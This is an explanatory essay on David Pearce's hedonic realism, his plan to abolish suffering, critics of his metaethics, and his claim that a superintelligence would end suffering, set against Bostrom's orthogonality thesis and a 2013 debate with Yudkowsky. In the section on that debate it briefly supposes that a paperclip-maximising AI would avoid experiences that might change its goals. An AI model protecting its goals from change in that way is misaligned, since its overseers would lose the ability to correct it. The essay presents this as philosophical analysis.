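# David Pearce's Hedonic Realism and the Claim That Superintelligence Would End Suffering

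## David Pearce and The Hedonistic Imperative

The British philosopher David Pearce believes that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's, would act to end suffering if it fully understood what suffering is like. He thinks suffering is objectively bad, and that no mind could fully grasp this and stay indifferent.

Pearce came to this claim from the older, more practical idea that biotechnology can and should remove suffering from all sentient life. He calls this the abolitionist project. He studied philosophy at Oxford and, according to the EA Forum's profile of him, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, with Nick Bostrom in 1998. Transhumanists favour using technology to overcome human biological limits. Bostrom later became known for arguing that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, a view Pearce disputes.

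### What the manifesto proposes

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would remove every kind of unpleasant experience from the living world over "the next thousand years or so". He included grief, anxiety and everyday discontent as well as physical pain. He expected the last unpleasant experience on Earth to be datable exactly and to occur well before the end of the fourth millennium, and guessed that it might be a minor pain in some obscure marine invertebrate.

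Pearce argues that natural selection favoured the genes behind pain and low mood because these states, though they feel terrible, helped animals survive and breed. Evolution also gave each person a hedonic set-point. Hedonic tone is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels, and the set-point is the level to which it usually returns after good or bad news. His examples are lottery winners and newlyweds, whose mood soon returns to its usual level. He concludes that no political or economic reform can make people lastingly happy while the set-point stays the same. The manifesto presents these examples as common knowledge, without measurements. Its argument depends heavily on them, because there would be less need to rewrite anyone's genome if better circumstances could permanently raise mood.

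Pearce looked to drugs for the near term. In the early 1950s, doctors at an American sanatorium gave tuberculosis patients a drug called iproniazid. After a few weeks many of them became exceptionally happy, although most had not been depressed before, and they did not develop a tolerance to the effect. Pearce took this as a sign that a slow-acting drug could lift mood for years without the bingeing that fast-acting drugs encourage. He saw such drugs as a stopgap until gene therapy could enlarge the brain's main reward circuit, the mesolimbic dopamine system, and weaken the feedback that limits it. Parents would then choose genes for high mood before their children were born.

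The plan extends to other animals because Pearce thinks they experience most of the world's suffering. Meat grown from cells would replace animal farming. Wild herbivores would live in managed habitats and receive long-acting contraceptives, and humans would stop breeding predators such as lions and domestic cats.

Pearce called the book a "hand-waving, cross-disciplinary romp" and expected specialists to wince at its neuroscience. His updated abstract, on BLTC Research's *The Hedonistic Imperative* page, adds genome editing and AI-assisted drug discovery to the list of tools and describes the project as "ambitious, implausible, but technically feasible".

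### Gradients of bliss

An obvious objection to abolishing suffering is that pain is useful. It stops people from leaving a hand on a hot stove, and discontent gets them out of bed. Laboratory rats with electrodes in their reward circuits will press a lever for days and ignore food, and a civilisation could not function if people behaved that way. Pearce treats such a life as one permissible choice among many, but not as a good illustration of what he proposes.

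His alternative is "gradients of bliss," moods that still rise and fall with events but never drop below hedonic zero, the neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant experience. He argues that a signal needs differences, but that they can lie anywhere on the scale. Suppose that human experience today runs from −10 to +10 and that redesigned life runs from +70 to +100. A person today who hears that a friend is ill might fall from +3 to −6. A person on the later scale might fall from +95 to +75. The second drop is larger and carries at least as much information, yet it ends far above the best that anyone feels now. In posts collected on his website, HedWeb (2026), Pearce compares this arrangement to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasant throughout.

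Pearce argues that +75 need not feel bad to someone used to +95, just as the lesser of two pains does not become a pleasure. This works only if hedonic zero is fixed. If the brain sets zero by comparison with what it is used to, even a range of high pleasures would come to center on zero. Pearce points to the rats, which never seem to tire of the stimulation and need no lows to keep them interested. That is some support, but lever-pressing shows only that a rat keeps wanting the current, not that it enjoys it.

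### The case of Jo Cameron

Some people already live near the top of today's hedonic range. In the interview *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), Pearce gave the example of Jo Cameron, a woman in Scotland who feels almost no pain and hardly ever worries. He wants scientists to study people like her as forerunners of a happier species.

Two medical papers describe her case without naming her. In *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide*, Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) reported that at 66 she had hand surgery that is normally very painful afterwards. She took nothing stronger than paracetamol, even after the nerve block wore off, and rated her pain at 0 out of 10 until she went home the next day. She had got through a hip replacement a year earlier in much the same way.

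The team found that she has a common variant of FAAH, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like molecule that the body makes. The variant weakens the enzyme. She also lacks a stretch of about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighbouring gene, which the team named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than that of four control subjects, and about three times as much of two related molecules. To see what the missing stretch does, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, cut it out of one copy of the chromosome in human kidney cells. The cells then produced about half as much FAAH messenger RNA, the working copy of the gene.

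These findings are good evidence about a molecular pathway but weak evidence about happiness. The comparison within the patient's family concerns pain. Her son has the deletion without the FAAH variant and is partly insensitive to pain, while her mother and daughter have no deletion and feel pain normally. Habib and colleagues did not report how cheerful these relatives are. They described the patient as happy and optimistic, and she scored zero on one questionnaire for anxiety and another for depression. But a zero on a depression test indicates an absence of symptoms, not how far above hedonic zero someone lives. With only one patient, researchers also cannot separate the effect of the genes from that of temperament or upbringing.

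Her condition also has drawbacks. She often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed an injury, she had severe joint damage that did not hurt, and she loses words in mid-sentence. She therefore lacks part of the warning signal that Pearce wants to keep. Gradients of bliss would have to warn her about a hot stove without hurting her, and her mutations don't do this. Drug companies have not managed to copy the benefits either. Mikaeili and colleagues note that firms have spent two decades on drugs that block FAAH and none has reached the clinic. One caused a lethal brain reaction in a trial, which researchers later traced to the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH.

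### Two kinds of utilitarianism

Pearce's moral motive comes from negative utilitarianism. Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on well-being, and negative utilitarians hold that the overriding moral aim is to reduce suffering. Classical utilitarians aim to maximise the total of happiness minus suffering, so they think enough happiness in one place can make up for pain in another. Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas describes a joyful city that depends on the torment of a single child. A classical utilitarian could accept this bargain if the city were large and happy enough, but Pearce would refuse it no matter how large the city was.

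In his version, happiness counts only as a tiebreaker between outcomes that contain equal suffering. He nevertheless writes a lot about bliss. His explanation in the interview with Joy is that boredom, disappointment and the faintest regret are suffering too, so a life free of all of them would have to be wonderful. This does not quite follow, because neither a life spent exactly at hedonic zero nor an empty universe would contain any suffering. Pearce acknowledged in 1995 that negative utilitarianism would require ending the world if nothing else could end suffering. He says he has no plans to do this, and he worries that discussing the doctrine drives people away from the project.

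A person can support the project while rejecting the doctrine. Pearce argued in the manifesto that classical and negative utilitarians should both back the same programme, since the surest way to prevent misery is to fill life with pleasure. He now looks for allies well outside utilitarianism. He points out that the World Health Organization already defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and that the Bible doesn't forbid people to edit their genes. His favourite comparison is with anaesthesia. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* recounts that in 1847 the *New York Journal of Medicine* carried the opinion that surgery needed pain. Hardly anyone thinks so now, and people changed their minds without first settling the foundations of ethics.

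The programme also does not require hedonic realism, a convenient name for Pearce's view that the goodness of pleasure and the badness of suffering are objective facts. He told readers of the manifesto that they could skip his defence of this view. Someone who thinks that moral judgements merely express preferences can still prefer a world without depression. The claim about superintelligence depends much more on hedonic realism. If the badness of suffering is not a fact, a superintelligence cannot discover it, and Pearce has no reason to expect that understanding alone would motivate a superintelligence to end suffering.

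### Vinding's objection

Magnus Vinding, a writer on ethics who shares Pearce's view that minimising suffering comes first, supports the abolition of suffering in principle. But he doubts that people who want to reduce suffering should spend their limited time and money promoting it. In *Priorities for reducing suffering*, published in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), he rests his case mainly on worst-case outcomes. He argues that most of the suffering we should expect in future lies in a few terrible scenarios in which it multiplies out of control. A future in which humanity completes Pearce's project a century early is almost by definition not one of those. Vinding therefore thinks effort should go to improving the values and politics that might let such a disaster happen.

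He adds that the main obstacle to the project is humanity's unwillingness, which more genetics will not change. He also notes that some studies link past suffering to greater empathy. If anyone edits human traits, compassion might be a better place to start than the capacity for pain. He also dislikes the word "abolish". People care more about saving ten out of ten than ten out of a hundred, even though the benefit is the same, so a promise to end all suffering may draw attention away from work that would prevent more of it.

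Pearce has argued that a serious debate about the future of sentient life can begin only when people know what is technically possible. Vinding replies that everyone knows how to end factory farming and no new technology is necessary, yet most people go on paying for it. This is a strong reply, and Pearce's own accounts of why progress is slow tend to confirm it.

Pearce has a better case for his hopeful framing. In his HedWeb posts he remarks that an ethics concerned only with suffering depresses people and loses most of its audience, although he admits that he does not know the right balance. Vinding grants something similar, and says he came to care about suffering largely because of Pearce's vision of universal happiness. None of this answers the argument from worst cases. Vinding reports that Pearce agrees in conversation that avoiding the worst outcomes is plausibly the main priority.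 Whether promoting abolition helps avoid them remains in dispute. In *Controlling for a thinker's big idea*, Vinding says he thinks Pearce is overconfident that promoting abolition is the best use of extra resources.

### A shorter timescale

Pearce's estimates of when suffering will end have changed, though not steadily. In the 2025 interview he expected suffering to last at least several more centuries, mostly for political reasons. He said that genes for low mood will persist unless all prospective parents agree to edit their children's genomes, and that the scandal over He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who produced the first gene-edited babies, had stalled that work. Factory farming was still spreading because it is so cheap, and winning worldwide consent to redesign wild nature would be hardest of all. Yet in the same year Pearce gave a talk entitled "A Hundred Year Plan To Fix The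 Problem of Suffering".

In 2026 Pearce wrote on HedWeb that the rise of modern AI had taken him by surprise, and he wondered whether AI could "fix the problem of suffering this century" instead of over hundreds of years. He believes that a system similar to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could design combinations of genes for a lifelong high set-point. He suggests that changes to a dozen or so genes, including FAAH and FAAH-OUT, might make unpleasant experience trivial. He concedes that many genes act together on mood and that each also does other things, which the Cameron case supports.

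The AI in this forecast is a tool that would search for gene combinations because people asked it to. It would not need to understand suffering or care about it, and Pearce thinks that digital computers feel nothing. People would still have to want the result. The technical obstacles seem far smaller to Pearce than they did thirty years ago, but he fears that the social and political ones make the whole vision utopian, and he does not know how the idea could enter mainstream politics.

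## The argument that suffering is objectively bad

Pearce's claim about superintelligence rests on hedonic realism, which he first defended in the second chapter of the manifesto. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, gave a shorter version that relies more heavily on pain. He does not number his steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Experiences are physical states of the brain, so facts about them are objective facts about the world.
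2. Agony matters by its very nature, and whoever feels it knows this.
3. The "ought" is therefore part of the experience. Someone whose hand is in a fire needs no moral theory to know that it should come out.
4. No subject of experience is special, so what is bad for one subject is bad wherever it occurs.

"Objective" can mean several things here. A toothache is objective in the sense that it really occurs, and anyone who denies that the patient has one is wrong. Its badness is objective in a stronger sense if it does not depend on anyone's attitudes, including the patient's own wish for the pain to stop. Its badness is objective in the strongest sense if it gives everyone, even a stranger in the next room, a reason to help.

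Step 1 requires only that suffering really occurs. Step 2 requires that its badness not depend on attitudes. Step 3 adds a reason for the person who is suffering, and step 4 extends that reason to everyone else. A critic can accept any of these steps and reject the next.

### Experience as part of the physical world

Pearce starts with the colour red. A tomato reflects light of certain wavelengths, but neither the light nor the tomato contains the red that a person sees. People see red in dreams, and electrically stimulating the right part of the cortex can produce a flash of red in a dark room. Pearce concludes that red is a property of certain brain states. Brains are part of the world, so the world contains red, and "I am seeing red" is either true or false.

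He thinks the same is true of pain and of value. Whether someone has a headache is not a matter of opinion, even though the headache exists only in a mind. People call such experiences "subjective" because they exist only in a mind, and then mistakenly treat them as matters of opinion. In his view, physics does not exclude facts about experience, because its equations describe how matter behaves but not what it is like in itself. In 2012 Pearce said that first-person facts are as objective as the rest mass of the electron, although he assumed only "provisionally" that all mental states are physical states.

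Some philosophers, known as illusionists, deny that experiences have felt qualities of this kind. They think the brain is wired to avoid certain inputs, and people mistake this tendency for awfulness in the sensation. If illusionists are right, the argument fails at its first step, but most people find it very hard to believe that pain has no felt quality. The argument also needs less than Pearce assumes, because a dualist, who thinks that the mind is not physical, can agree that headaches really occur.

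The larger problem is that little follows from this. Pearce raised the difficulty himself with the example of Hitler, who sincerely found it valuable to persecute Jews. If value is a quality of the experience of finding something valuable, then the persecution seems to have been valuable.

Pearce's reply depends on his view that nobody perceives the outside world directly. He thinks each brain runs a simulation, much like a dream, and signals from the senses help select its contents. On this view, Hitler's simulation contained monsters, and the horror he felt at them was real. His catastrophic error was to locate that horror in actual people. Hitler and his victims therefore never strictly contradicted each other, since their judgements were about different things.

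Pearce grants that some readers may find this consequence unacceptable, and it is hard to accept. By the same reasoning, someone who condemns Hitler is judging a figure in their own simulation, and no two people ever really disagree about right and wrong.

The later version of the argument avoids this problem more simply. In 1995 Pearce called equating value with happiness "untenably simplistic" and said only that people find happiness valuable unless they have some reason not to. By 2012 he held that nothing matters inherently without hedonic tone, and that the pleasure-pain axis is the world's own measure of importance. On that view, Hitler's approval of the persecution matters only for whatever pleasure it gave him, and his victims' agony was vastly greater.

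### Feeling bad and being bad

The argument now depends on what agony is like. Pearce doubts that the sentence "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter" makes sense. He says that anyone who thinks another person's agony doesn't matter has failed to represent it adequately. He had made a similar point in the manifesto. It makes no sense to ask whether an experience that someone finds really painful is really painful, and he thinks it makes no more sense to ask whether one that someone finds really valuable is really valuable.

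Pearce argues that evolution does not explain this certainty away. Animals that hated injury left more offspring, which explains why brains came to produce pain in response to burns, but in his view this does not explain why pain feels the way it does. Similarly, if some people had been telepathic, biologists could explain why telepaths had outbred everyone else without being able to explain telepathy itself.

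In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that arguments of this type conflate the claim that pain feels bad, which describes an experience, with the claim that people have reason to prevent it. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters, can fully accept the first claim and still reject the second. Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that people know directly, and perhaps infallibly, how their own pleasures and pains feel, but he denies that this knowledge extends to the value of those experiences.

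If value is something over and above the natural world, introspection reveals pleasure but not the extra property of goodness that is supposed to accompany it. Carlsmith points out that everyone would have the same experiences and beliefs about value as they do now even if eating bricks were good and pleasure were not.

If value is instead identical with something natural, as the manifesto holds, Pearce needs a reason to identify badness with how pain feels and not with, say, the frustration of people's wishes. Closer attention to the pain cannot provide that reason. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, includes the same condition. It treats pleasure as an objective feature of nature, and goodness as one too if goodness is identical with pleasure.

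Carlsmith illustrates the point with Phoebe, a physicist who has refused in writing to enter a machine that would give her a more pleasant but illusory life. A well-meaning neighbour drugs her and puts her in it anyway. A witness has a strong intuition that this is wrong, however much she enjoys herself. The witness's direct knowledge of pleasure gives him no reason to trust his intuition that pleasure is good and discard this one. Carlsmith found no account in Pearce's work of what makes the word "goodness" refer to one natural property instead of another. He suspects that some of Pearce's remarks are either confused or mere insistence.

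### Rawlette's definition of goodness

The fullest academic attempt to supply such an account is the theory in philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's 2016 book *The Feeling of Value*, which she summarises in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*. She holds that people observe basic moral facts all the time, in the goodness and badness of their own experiences.

Her theory is based on an account of where the concept of goodness comes from. As Carlsmith reconstructs it, a person first has the feeling that hot baths and biscuits both produce, then forms a concept of that feeling, which is the concept of goodness. "Good" fundamentally means the way pleasure feels. People go on to apply the concept to outside things such as freedom or knowledge, just as they take redness to be in the tomato.

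If Rawlette is right, feeling bad and being bad are the same thing, so Pearce's remark about agony is true by definition. But the definition is hard to accept. It seems intelligible to ask whether a torturer's pleasure is good to any degree, and many people would say that it isn't. Rawlette has to regard their answer as incoherent. Carlsmith adds that introspection cannot confirm a theory about how people acquired a concept. Her argument therefore rests mostly on the definition and very little on direct knowledge of pleasure.

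Pearce and Rawlette both compare value with colour, and both think that people mistakenly locate it in outside objects. But her case rests on the meaning of "good", so it does not need his theory that perception is dreamlike. She also identifies goodness with the feeling of pleasure, which Pearce declined to do in 1995, and she gives suffering no special priority. She had already argued for classical hedonistic utilitarianism in her doctoral dissertation, written under her earlier name (Hewitt 2008). The comparison with colour does not support the priority Pearce gives to suffering either, and he thinks that naturalised value favours the classical view.

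Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, suspects that hedonists' claims about pleasure go beyond what they find in it. When people call pleasure good, they may mean that it is unobjectionable, other things being equal, and that people often come to want it, which hardly anyone denies. Or they may mean that everyone should value all pleasures, that more is always better, and that no state without pleasure is desirable in itself. These are claims about how to live, and Gloor argues that nobody could establish them by attending to how pleasure feels. He thinks realists read their own intuitions into the feeling and then assume everyone shares them. He offers himself as a counterexample, since he would choose a short, easy life over hard work that led to millions of years of happiness, even though he doesn't think pleasure feels different to him than it does to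 a hedonist.

Katz (2008) has a partial answer. People can project their feelings onto outside things, as when disgust makes a harmless food seem foul. But someone who judges that his own suffering is bad is not judging anything outside himself, so it is hard to see what he would be projecting his feelings onto.

This answer is more convincing for suffering than for pleasure. It is much harder to imagine being indifferent to burning alive than to extra bliss. Pearce cares mainly about suffering, so he could drop the claim that more pleasure is always better. But his negative utilitarianism would still require him to show that suffering outweighs everything else, and the awfulness of agony does not establish that.

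### People who do not mind their pain

Some people do seem indifferent to pain. Patients with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows damage to a brain region called the insula, say that a pinprick hurts but that they don't mind it. Some smile or laugh when pricked and make little effort to pull away. Such a patient could apparently say sincerely that he is in pain and that it doesn't matter.

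Asymbolia seems to support the view that pain is bad only because the person who has it wants it to stop. In *Hedonism*, Chris Heathwood discusses such theories, including Derek Parfit's idea that what pains have in common is being unwanted. On such a theory, the badness of agony is still real, but it comes from the sufferer's attitude. Attitudes towards other things might then have the same standing. Phoebe's refusal to enter the machine is also an attitude, so a mind that respected attitudes would have to count it.

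*Hedonic Value* (Rachels, 1998) defends the opposite view, that unpleasantness belongs to an experience itself and does not depend on anyone's attitude to it. A defender of Pearce can use this view to respond to asymbolia. Pain has a sensory side, which registers the location and kind of injury, and an unpleasant side. If asymbolia removes the unpleasantness, the patient has a painful sensation but is not suffering, and so is not a counterexample to Pearce's sentence, which was about agony.

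This defence weakens Pearce's argument if "agony" simply means pain that someone minds terribly. Agony would then obviously matter to the person who has it, but the sentence would no longer support a value that is independent of attitudes. Pearce therefore needs the unpleasantness to be distinct from the minding, which means that someone could, in principle, feel the full unpleasantness and not mind it. Asymbolia cannot show whether this ever happens, because these patients may lack the unpleasantness as well.

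Monks and wounded soldiers are harder cases, because their brains are undamaged. Some monks have sat still while they burned to death, and some badly injured soldiers have shown little distress. Pearce admits that he has no adequate explanation. The monk may be in agony and hiding it through training, or intense concentration or the shock of battle may stop the unpleasantness from arising. Pearce could accept either explanation. He could less easily accept that they feel what anyone else would feel but do not mind, because the monk is dying for a cause and the soldier is going home. The badness of the experience would then depend on their attitudes. A calm face is compatible with all three explanations, so these cases do not settle which is right.

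### The hand in the fire

Even if agony matters by its nature, Pearce still has to show that it gives someone a reason to act. The philosopher David Hume questioned how anyone could derive what ought to be from what is. Pearce answers that a person whose hand is in a fire pulls it out without first solving Hume's problem. He argues that the "ought" is already part of the experience, as the thought "I-ought-not-to-be-in-this-dreadful-state".

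The example of the hand in the flame is weaker than it looks, because withdrawing the hand is a spinal reflex that can begin before the person feels any pain. A creature that felt nothing could have the same reflex. A toothache would suit Pearce's purpose better, because it can last for days. The patient has time to reflect on it, and it still seems to him that it ought to stop.

But people can have urges without having good reasons to act on them, such as the urge to smoke while trying to quit. Pearce considered a version of this objection in 1995, that experiences of value may be like tickles, which exist and may make people want to do something but do not oblige them to do it. He replied that the universe contains literally valuable experiences in the same way that it contains literally painful ones, but this only restates the claim in dispute. He seems to have been uneasy about his reply,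 since he ended the chapter by allowing that values might all be "glorified tickles". He claimed only a prima facie case that what people value is what is valuable.

Pearce could give a better reply. A smoker who craves a cigarette may be wrong to think it worth having. A person with a toothache wants to be rid of how it feels, and he knows how it feels, so he can hardly be making the smoker's mistake. This makes it plausible that he has a reason to end the pain, though other reasons may outweigh it. A father who reaches into a fire to save his child has a reason to pull his hand back, but a much stronger reason not to. Pearce needs only the claim that pain always gives the sufferer some reason to avoid it. A nihilist can still say that the toothache merely feels as if it ought to stop, and Pearce has no argument that rules this out.

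### From one person's pain to everyone's

The person in the fire has a reason to move his own hand. To show that everyone else has a reason to help him, Pearce appeals to impartiality. He thinks each person naturally treats his own experience as the centre of the world, a delusion that natural selection favoured. A mind without it would understand that a stranger's agony is just as real as its own. Pearce therefore regards the usual failure to grasp other people's suffering as intellectual as well as moral, and compares it to ignorance of the second law of thermodynamics.

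Pearce is careful to avoid the old mistake of inferring that if each person seeks their own happiness, each person seeks the happiness of all. He gives Genghis Khan as a counterexample.

Egoism is harder to exclude. Someone in London may know that it is raining in Tokyo and have no reason to open an umbrella. In the same way, an egoist can know every fact about a stranger's agony, including exactly what it feels like, without seeing any reason to do something about it. Carlsmith notes that hedonism is compatible with egoism, and even with an extreme form of it in which a person at each moment aims only at the pleasure of that moment.

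The usual reply to egoism is that it is arbitrary to count the experiences of some subjects and ignore those of others, as Hewitt argues. Rachels holds that another person's pain gives someone as much basic reason to act as his own does. If a toothache is bad purely because of how it feels, the same feeling should be equally bad in someone else. Katz, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, adds that suffering seems to give anyone who can prevent or end it a reason to do so.

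The egoist also has a problem with his own future. He visits the dentist today to avoid pain next month that he cannot feel now. If a pain he does not feel can give him a reason to act, he has to explain why a stranger's pain cannot. He could answer that next month's pain will be his own. Or he could take the extreme view and care only about the present moment, but then he would have no reason to see the dentist.

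These replies are good if pain is bad in itself, whatever anyone's attitude to it. The example of the hand in the fire gives little support to that assumption. It is persuasive because the burning person feels an urge to escape, which a bystander does not feel. Impartiality requires that pain be equally bad from every point of view, and one person's urge to escape his own pain does not show that it is. Pearce answers by imagining a mind that feels everyone's pain as its own, and so has the same reason to act on anyone's pain as the burning person has to act on his.

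## Whether understanding suffering would make a superintelligence act

Pearce imagines a superintelligence that would feel everyone's pain and act to end it. Nick Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could just as well devote itself to counting grains of sand. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that we can infer very little about what an agent wants from how intelligent it is, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis.

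### The orthogonality thesis

According to the thesis, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent can use for any purpose. He allows minor exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

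The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would sacrifice people if that produced more paperclips, even though it doesn't hate them. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like this than one with human values.

*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) describes a major philosophical objection, that perhaps nobody can hold certain true beliefs without being moved to act on them. If greater intelligence brings more true beliefs, a sufficiently intelligent agent will acquire these beliefs and the motives that come with them. Pearce makes this type of argument about the belief that someone is in agony.

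Bostrom anticipated the objection. It fails if Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without acquiring them. It might also be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that move anyone who fully comprehends them, but an agent could lack the faculty for comprehending them and still be a superb planner.

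Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but says the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains that the thesis requires only that at least one agent be possible for each combination of intelligence and goal, and that some designs can have only certain goals. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* adds that the usual arguments show that logic and physics rule out almost no combination, but not which combinations are likely. Pearce could therefore accept the thesis and still think that most superintelligences would care about suffering. To refute it, he has to show that a superintelligence indifferent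 to suffering is impossible.

### Full-spectrum superintelligence

Pearce admits that a callous superintelligence does not sound incoherent. His argument that it is nevertheless impossible has four steps:

1. A superintelligence must be able to represent every fundamental feature of the world.
2. First-person facts, such as what agony is like, are among those features.
3. To represent agony adequately, a mind must feel how urgently it ought to stop.
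4. A mind that feels this about everyone's agony will act to end it.

Pearce calls such a mind a full-spectrum superintelligence. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), he describes it as having a "seamless mastery of the formal and subjective properties of mind". His shorthand is "Turing plus Shulgin", after the computing pioneer Alan Turing and Alexander Shulgin, a chemist who invented psychedelic drugs and tried them on himself.

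Pearce illustrates the need for experience with a tribe of people blind from birth who reason very well. One of them takes a drug that gives him visual experiences. He is convinced that these are important but can't explain them to the others, who think he has gone mad. The story makes it plausible that reasoning cannot replace experience, but it does not show that experience motivates, since someone can see red for the first time without wanting anything new. Pearce thinks agony is different because it is inherently disturbing.

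Pearce's definition of full-spectrum superintelligence also assumes part of what his argument should prove. In 2012 he listed the abilities that such a mind needs, including a standard for telling the important from the trivial, which for him is the pleasure-pain axis. A mind that ranked paperclips above agony would therefore not qualify, whatever else it could do. Pearce even suggests that spreading extremely valuable experiences across the cosmos might be a criterion of full-spectrum superintelligence. He may define the term this way, but we can't infer from the definition how a powerful machine would behave.

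### Mirror-touch synaesthesia

Pearce models step 4 on mirror-touch synaesthesia, a real condition in which people feel sensations in their own bodies when they see someone else touched. He says that a person with this condition who watches you cut yourself may feel the pain as acutely as you do. A full-spectrum superintelligence would have a far more general version of this ability, covering every thought and feeling of every conscious being.

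Pearce gets from each person's pursuit of happiness to a concern for everyone's by considering a mind that feels all pain equally. Genghis Khan could seek his own happiness by harming others because he did not feel their pain. A mind that felt everyone's pain as its own would have no private interest to put first. Pearce writes that it grasps every first-person perspective "and acts accordingly". He is more cautious about what that action would involve, saying that "perhaps" it would respond to all the suffering within its reach as a burned person responds to the pain in his own hand.

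Pearce concludes that such a mind could not "wantonly" hurt anyone. But people often accept pain for the sake of a goal, as when they run a marathon or have a tooth pulled. If hurting someone else were just like hurting oneself, a fanatic willing to burn for his cause might be willing to burn others for it too. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer would torture people only to get more paperclips, so ruling out wanton harm would not rule out that torture.

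Looking away is also an easier way to stop feeling someone else's pain than helping them. Pearce grants that people with mirror-touch synaesthesia can behave badly, because their cognitive limits prevent them from acting rationally for the well-being of all. A superintelligence would not have those limits, but the argument then depends largely on its aiming to promote everyone's well-being, and shared sensation does not supply that aim by itself.

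### Two plans for making paperclips

Suppose a paperclip maximizer can make 1,000 paperclips with a plan that involves torturing a man, or 900 with a plan that hurts nobody. It ranks plans by the number of paperclips, so it chooses the first.

Now suppose it gains a perfect model of the man's pain. It can predict when he will scream, what he would give to make the torture stop, and how he will describe it years later. None of this changes the number of paperclips, so A still scores 100 higher.

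Predicting the man's pain changes the machine's choice only if the pain affects production. If the machine learns that the man's friends would take revenge by destroying 150 paperclips, A yields only 850 and the machine chooses B. It spares the man only as long as it expects that revenge.

The suffering itself would count only if the machine ranked plans differently. Suppose the torture amounts to 50 units of suffering, and the new score subtracts *w* paperclips for each unit. Plan A now scores 1,000 − 50*w*, so the machine chooses B only if *w* is greater than 2.

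| What changes | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 900 | A |
| Perfect prediction of the man's pain | 1,000 | 900 | A |
| His friends would destroy 150 paperclips | 850 | 900 | B |
| Suffering counts, with *w* = 1 | 950 | 900 | A |
| Suffering counts, with *w* = 3 | 850 | 900 | B |

When *w* is 1, the machine cares about the torture and goes ahead anyway. A negative utilitarian machine would rank plans by suffering first and use paperclips only to break ties, so it would choose B regardless of how many paperclips were at stake. The machine can't work out what *w* should be from information about the man, however much it has. Pearce has to claim that feeling the man's pain would determine *w*, and would always make it high enough for the machine to choose B.

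### The exchange with Yudkowsky

In 2013 Pearce debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, in comments on the forum LessWrong. Pearce posted as davidpearce.

Yudkowsky described the maximizer as a model that predicts the outcomes of actions, attached to a rule that selects the action expected to produce the most paperclips. It needs no capacity for pleasure or pain. It could know exactly how much Pearce wants happiness, and why he writes papers about it, without sharing the feeling or sympathising with him. For Yudkowsky, knowledge is the ability to narrow down the possible states of the world. The maximizer could do this perfectly well, so it would have nothing left to discover.

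Pearce replied that by "understand" he meant knowing what an experience is like by having it. A model of a bat's behaviour, for example, does not provide the bat's experience of echolocation. He granted that a paperclip maximizer might have no motive to learn what agony is like. But he argued that it would then be ignorant of a fundamental feature of nature, and he would not call it superintelligent.

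The maximizer might have a motive to remain ignorant. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them from change. If feeling agony would make the maximizer care about its victims, and it predicted this, it would expect to make fewer paperclips afterward and so would avoid the experience. Pearce's argument could still apply to a mind that had pain from the start, or one that first felt it by accident.

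Pearce insisted that "even a paperclipper cannot be indifferent" to agony that it feels itself. But a mind can care about its agony and still give it too little weight to change what it does. A participant called CCC observed that if the machine valued paperclips a million times more than pleasure, its pleasures and pains would hardly affect its behaviour. Another, Kawoomba, suggested that a detailed enough simulation of a suffering person would itself suffer, so part of the machine would be in pain. Even so, that pain would change the machine's behaviour only if it influenced the part that chooses between plans. One commenter compared a machine without that influence to a thrown rock with "suffering is wrong" painted on it, which would not swerve to avoid a person's head.

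Yudkowsky also tried to explain why Pearce's view is tempting. He proposed that the brain contains instructions to seek some states and avoid others. People cannot recognize these as instructions, so they experience them as a desirable or awful quality in the state itself. When they imagine another mind that knows this quality, they imagine that mind receiving the same instruction. Yudkowsky said he had read Pearce as a teenager and once held his view, but abandoned it in 2003. His explanation is a plausible conjecture about the brain. If it is right, agony moves everyone who feels it because of how human brains work, so we can't infer that it would move every possible mind.

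Pearce objected that happiness and motivation can occur separately. He cited reports that heroin produces bliss without desire, and said that scientists can produce desire without pleasure by boosting dopamine while blocking the brain's opioid system. Yudkowsky answered that bliss must at least leave a person wanting to repeat it. Pearce's evidence challenges Yudkowsky's account, but it challenges Pearce's own account more. If a mind can feel bliss without being moved to seek it, a mind may also be able to feel agony without being moved to end it. Pearce would have to show that suffering, unlike bliss, necessarily motivates.

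### The parity objection

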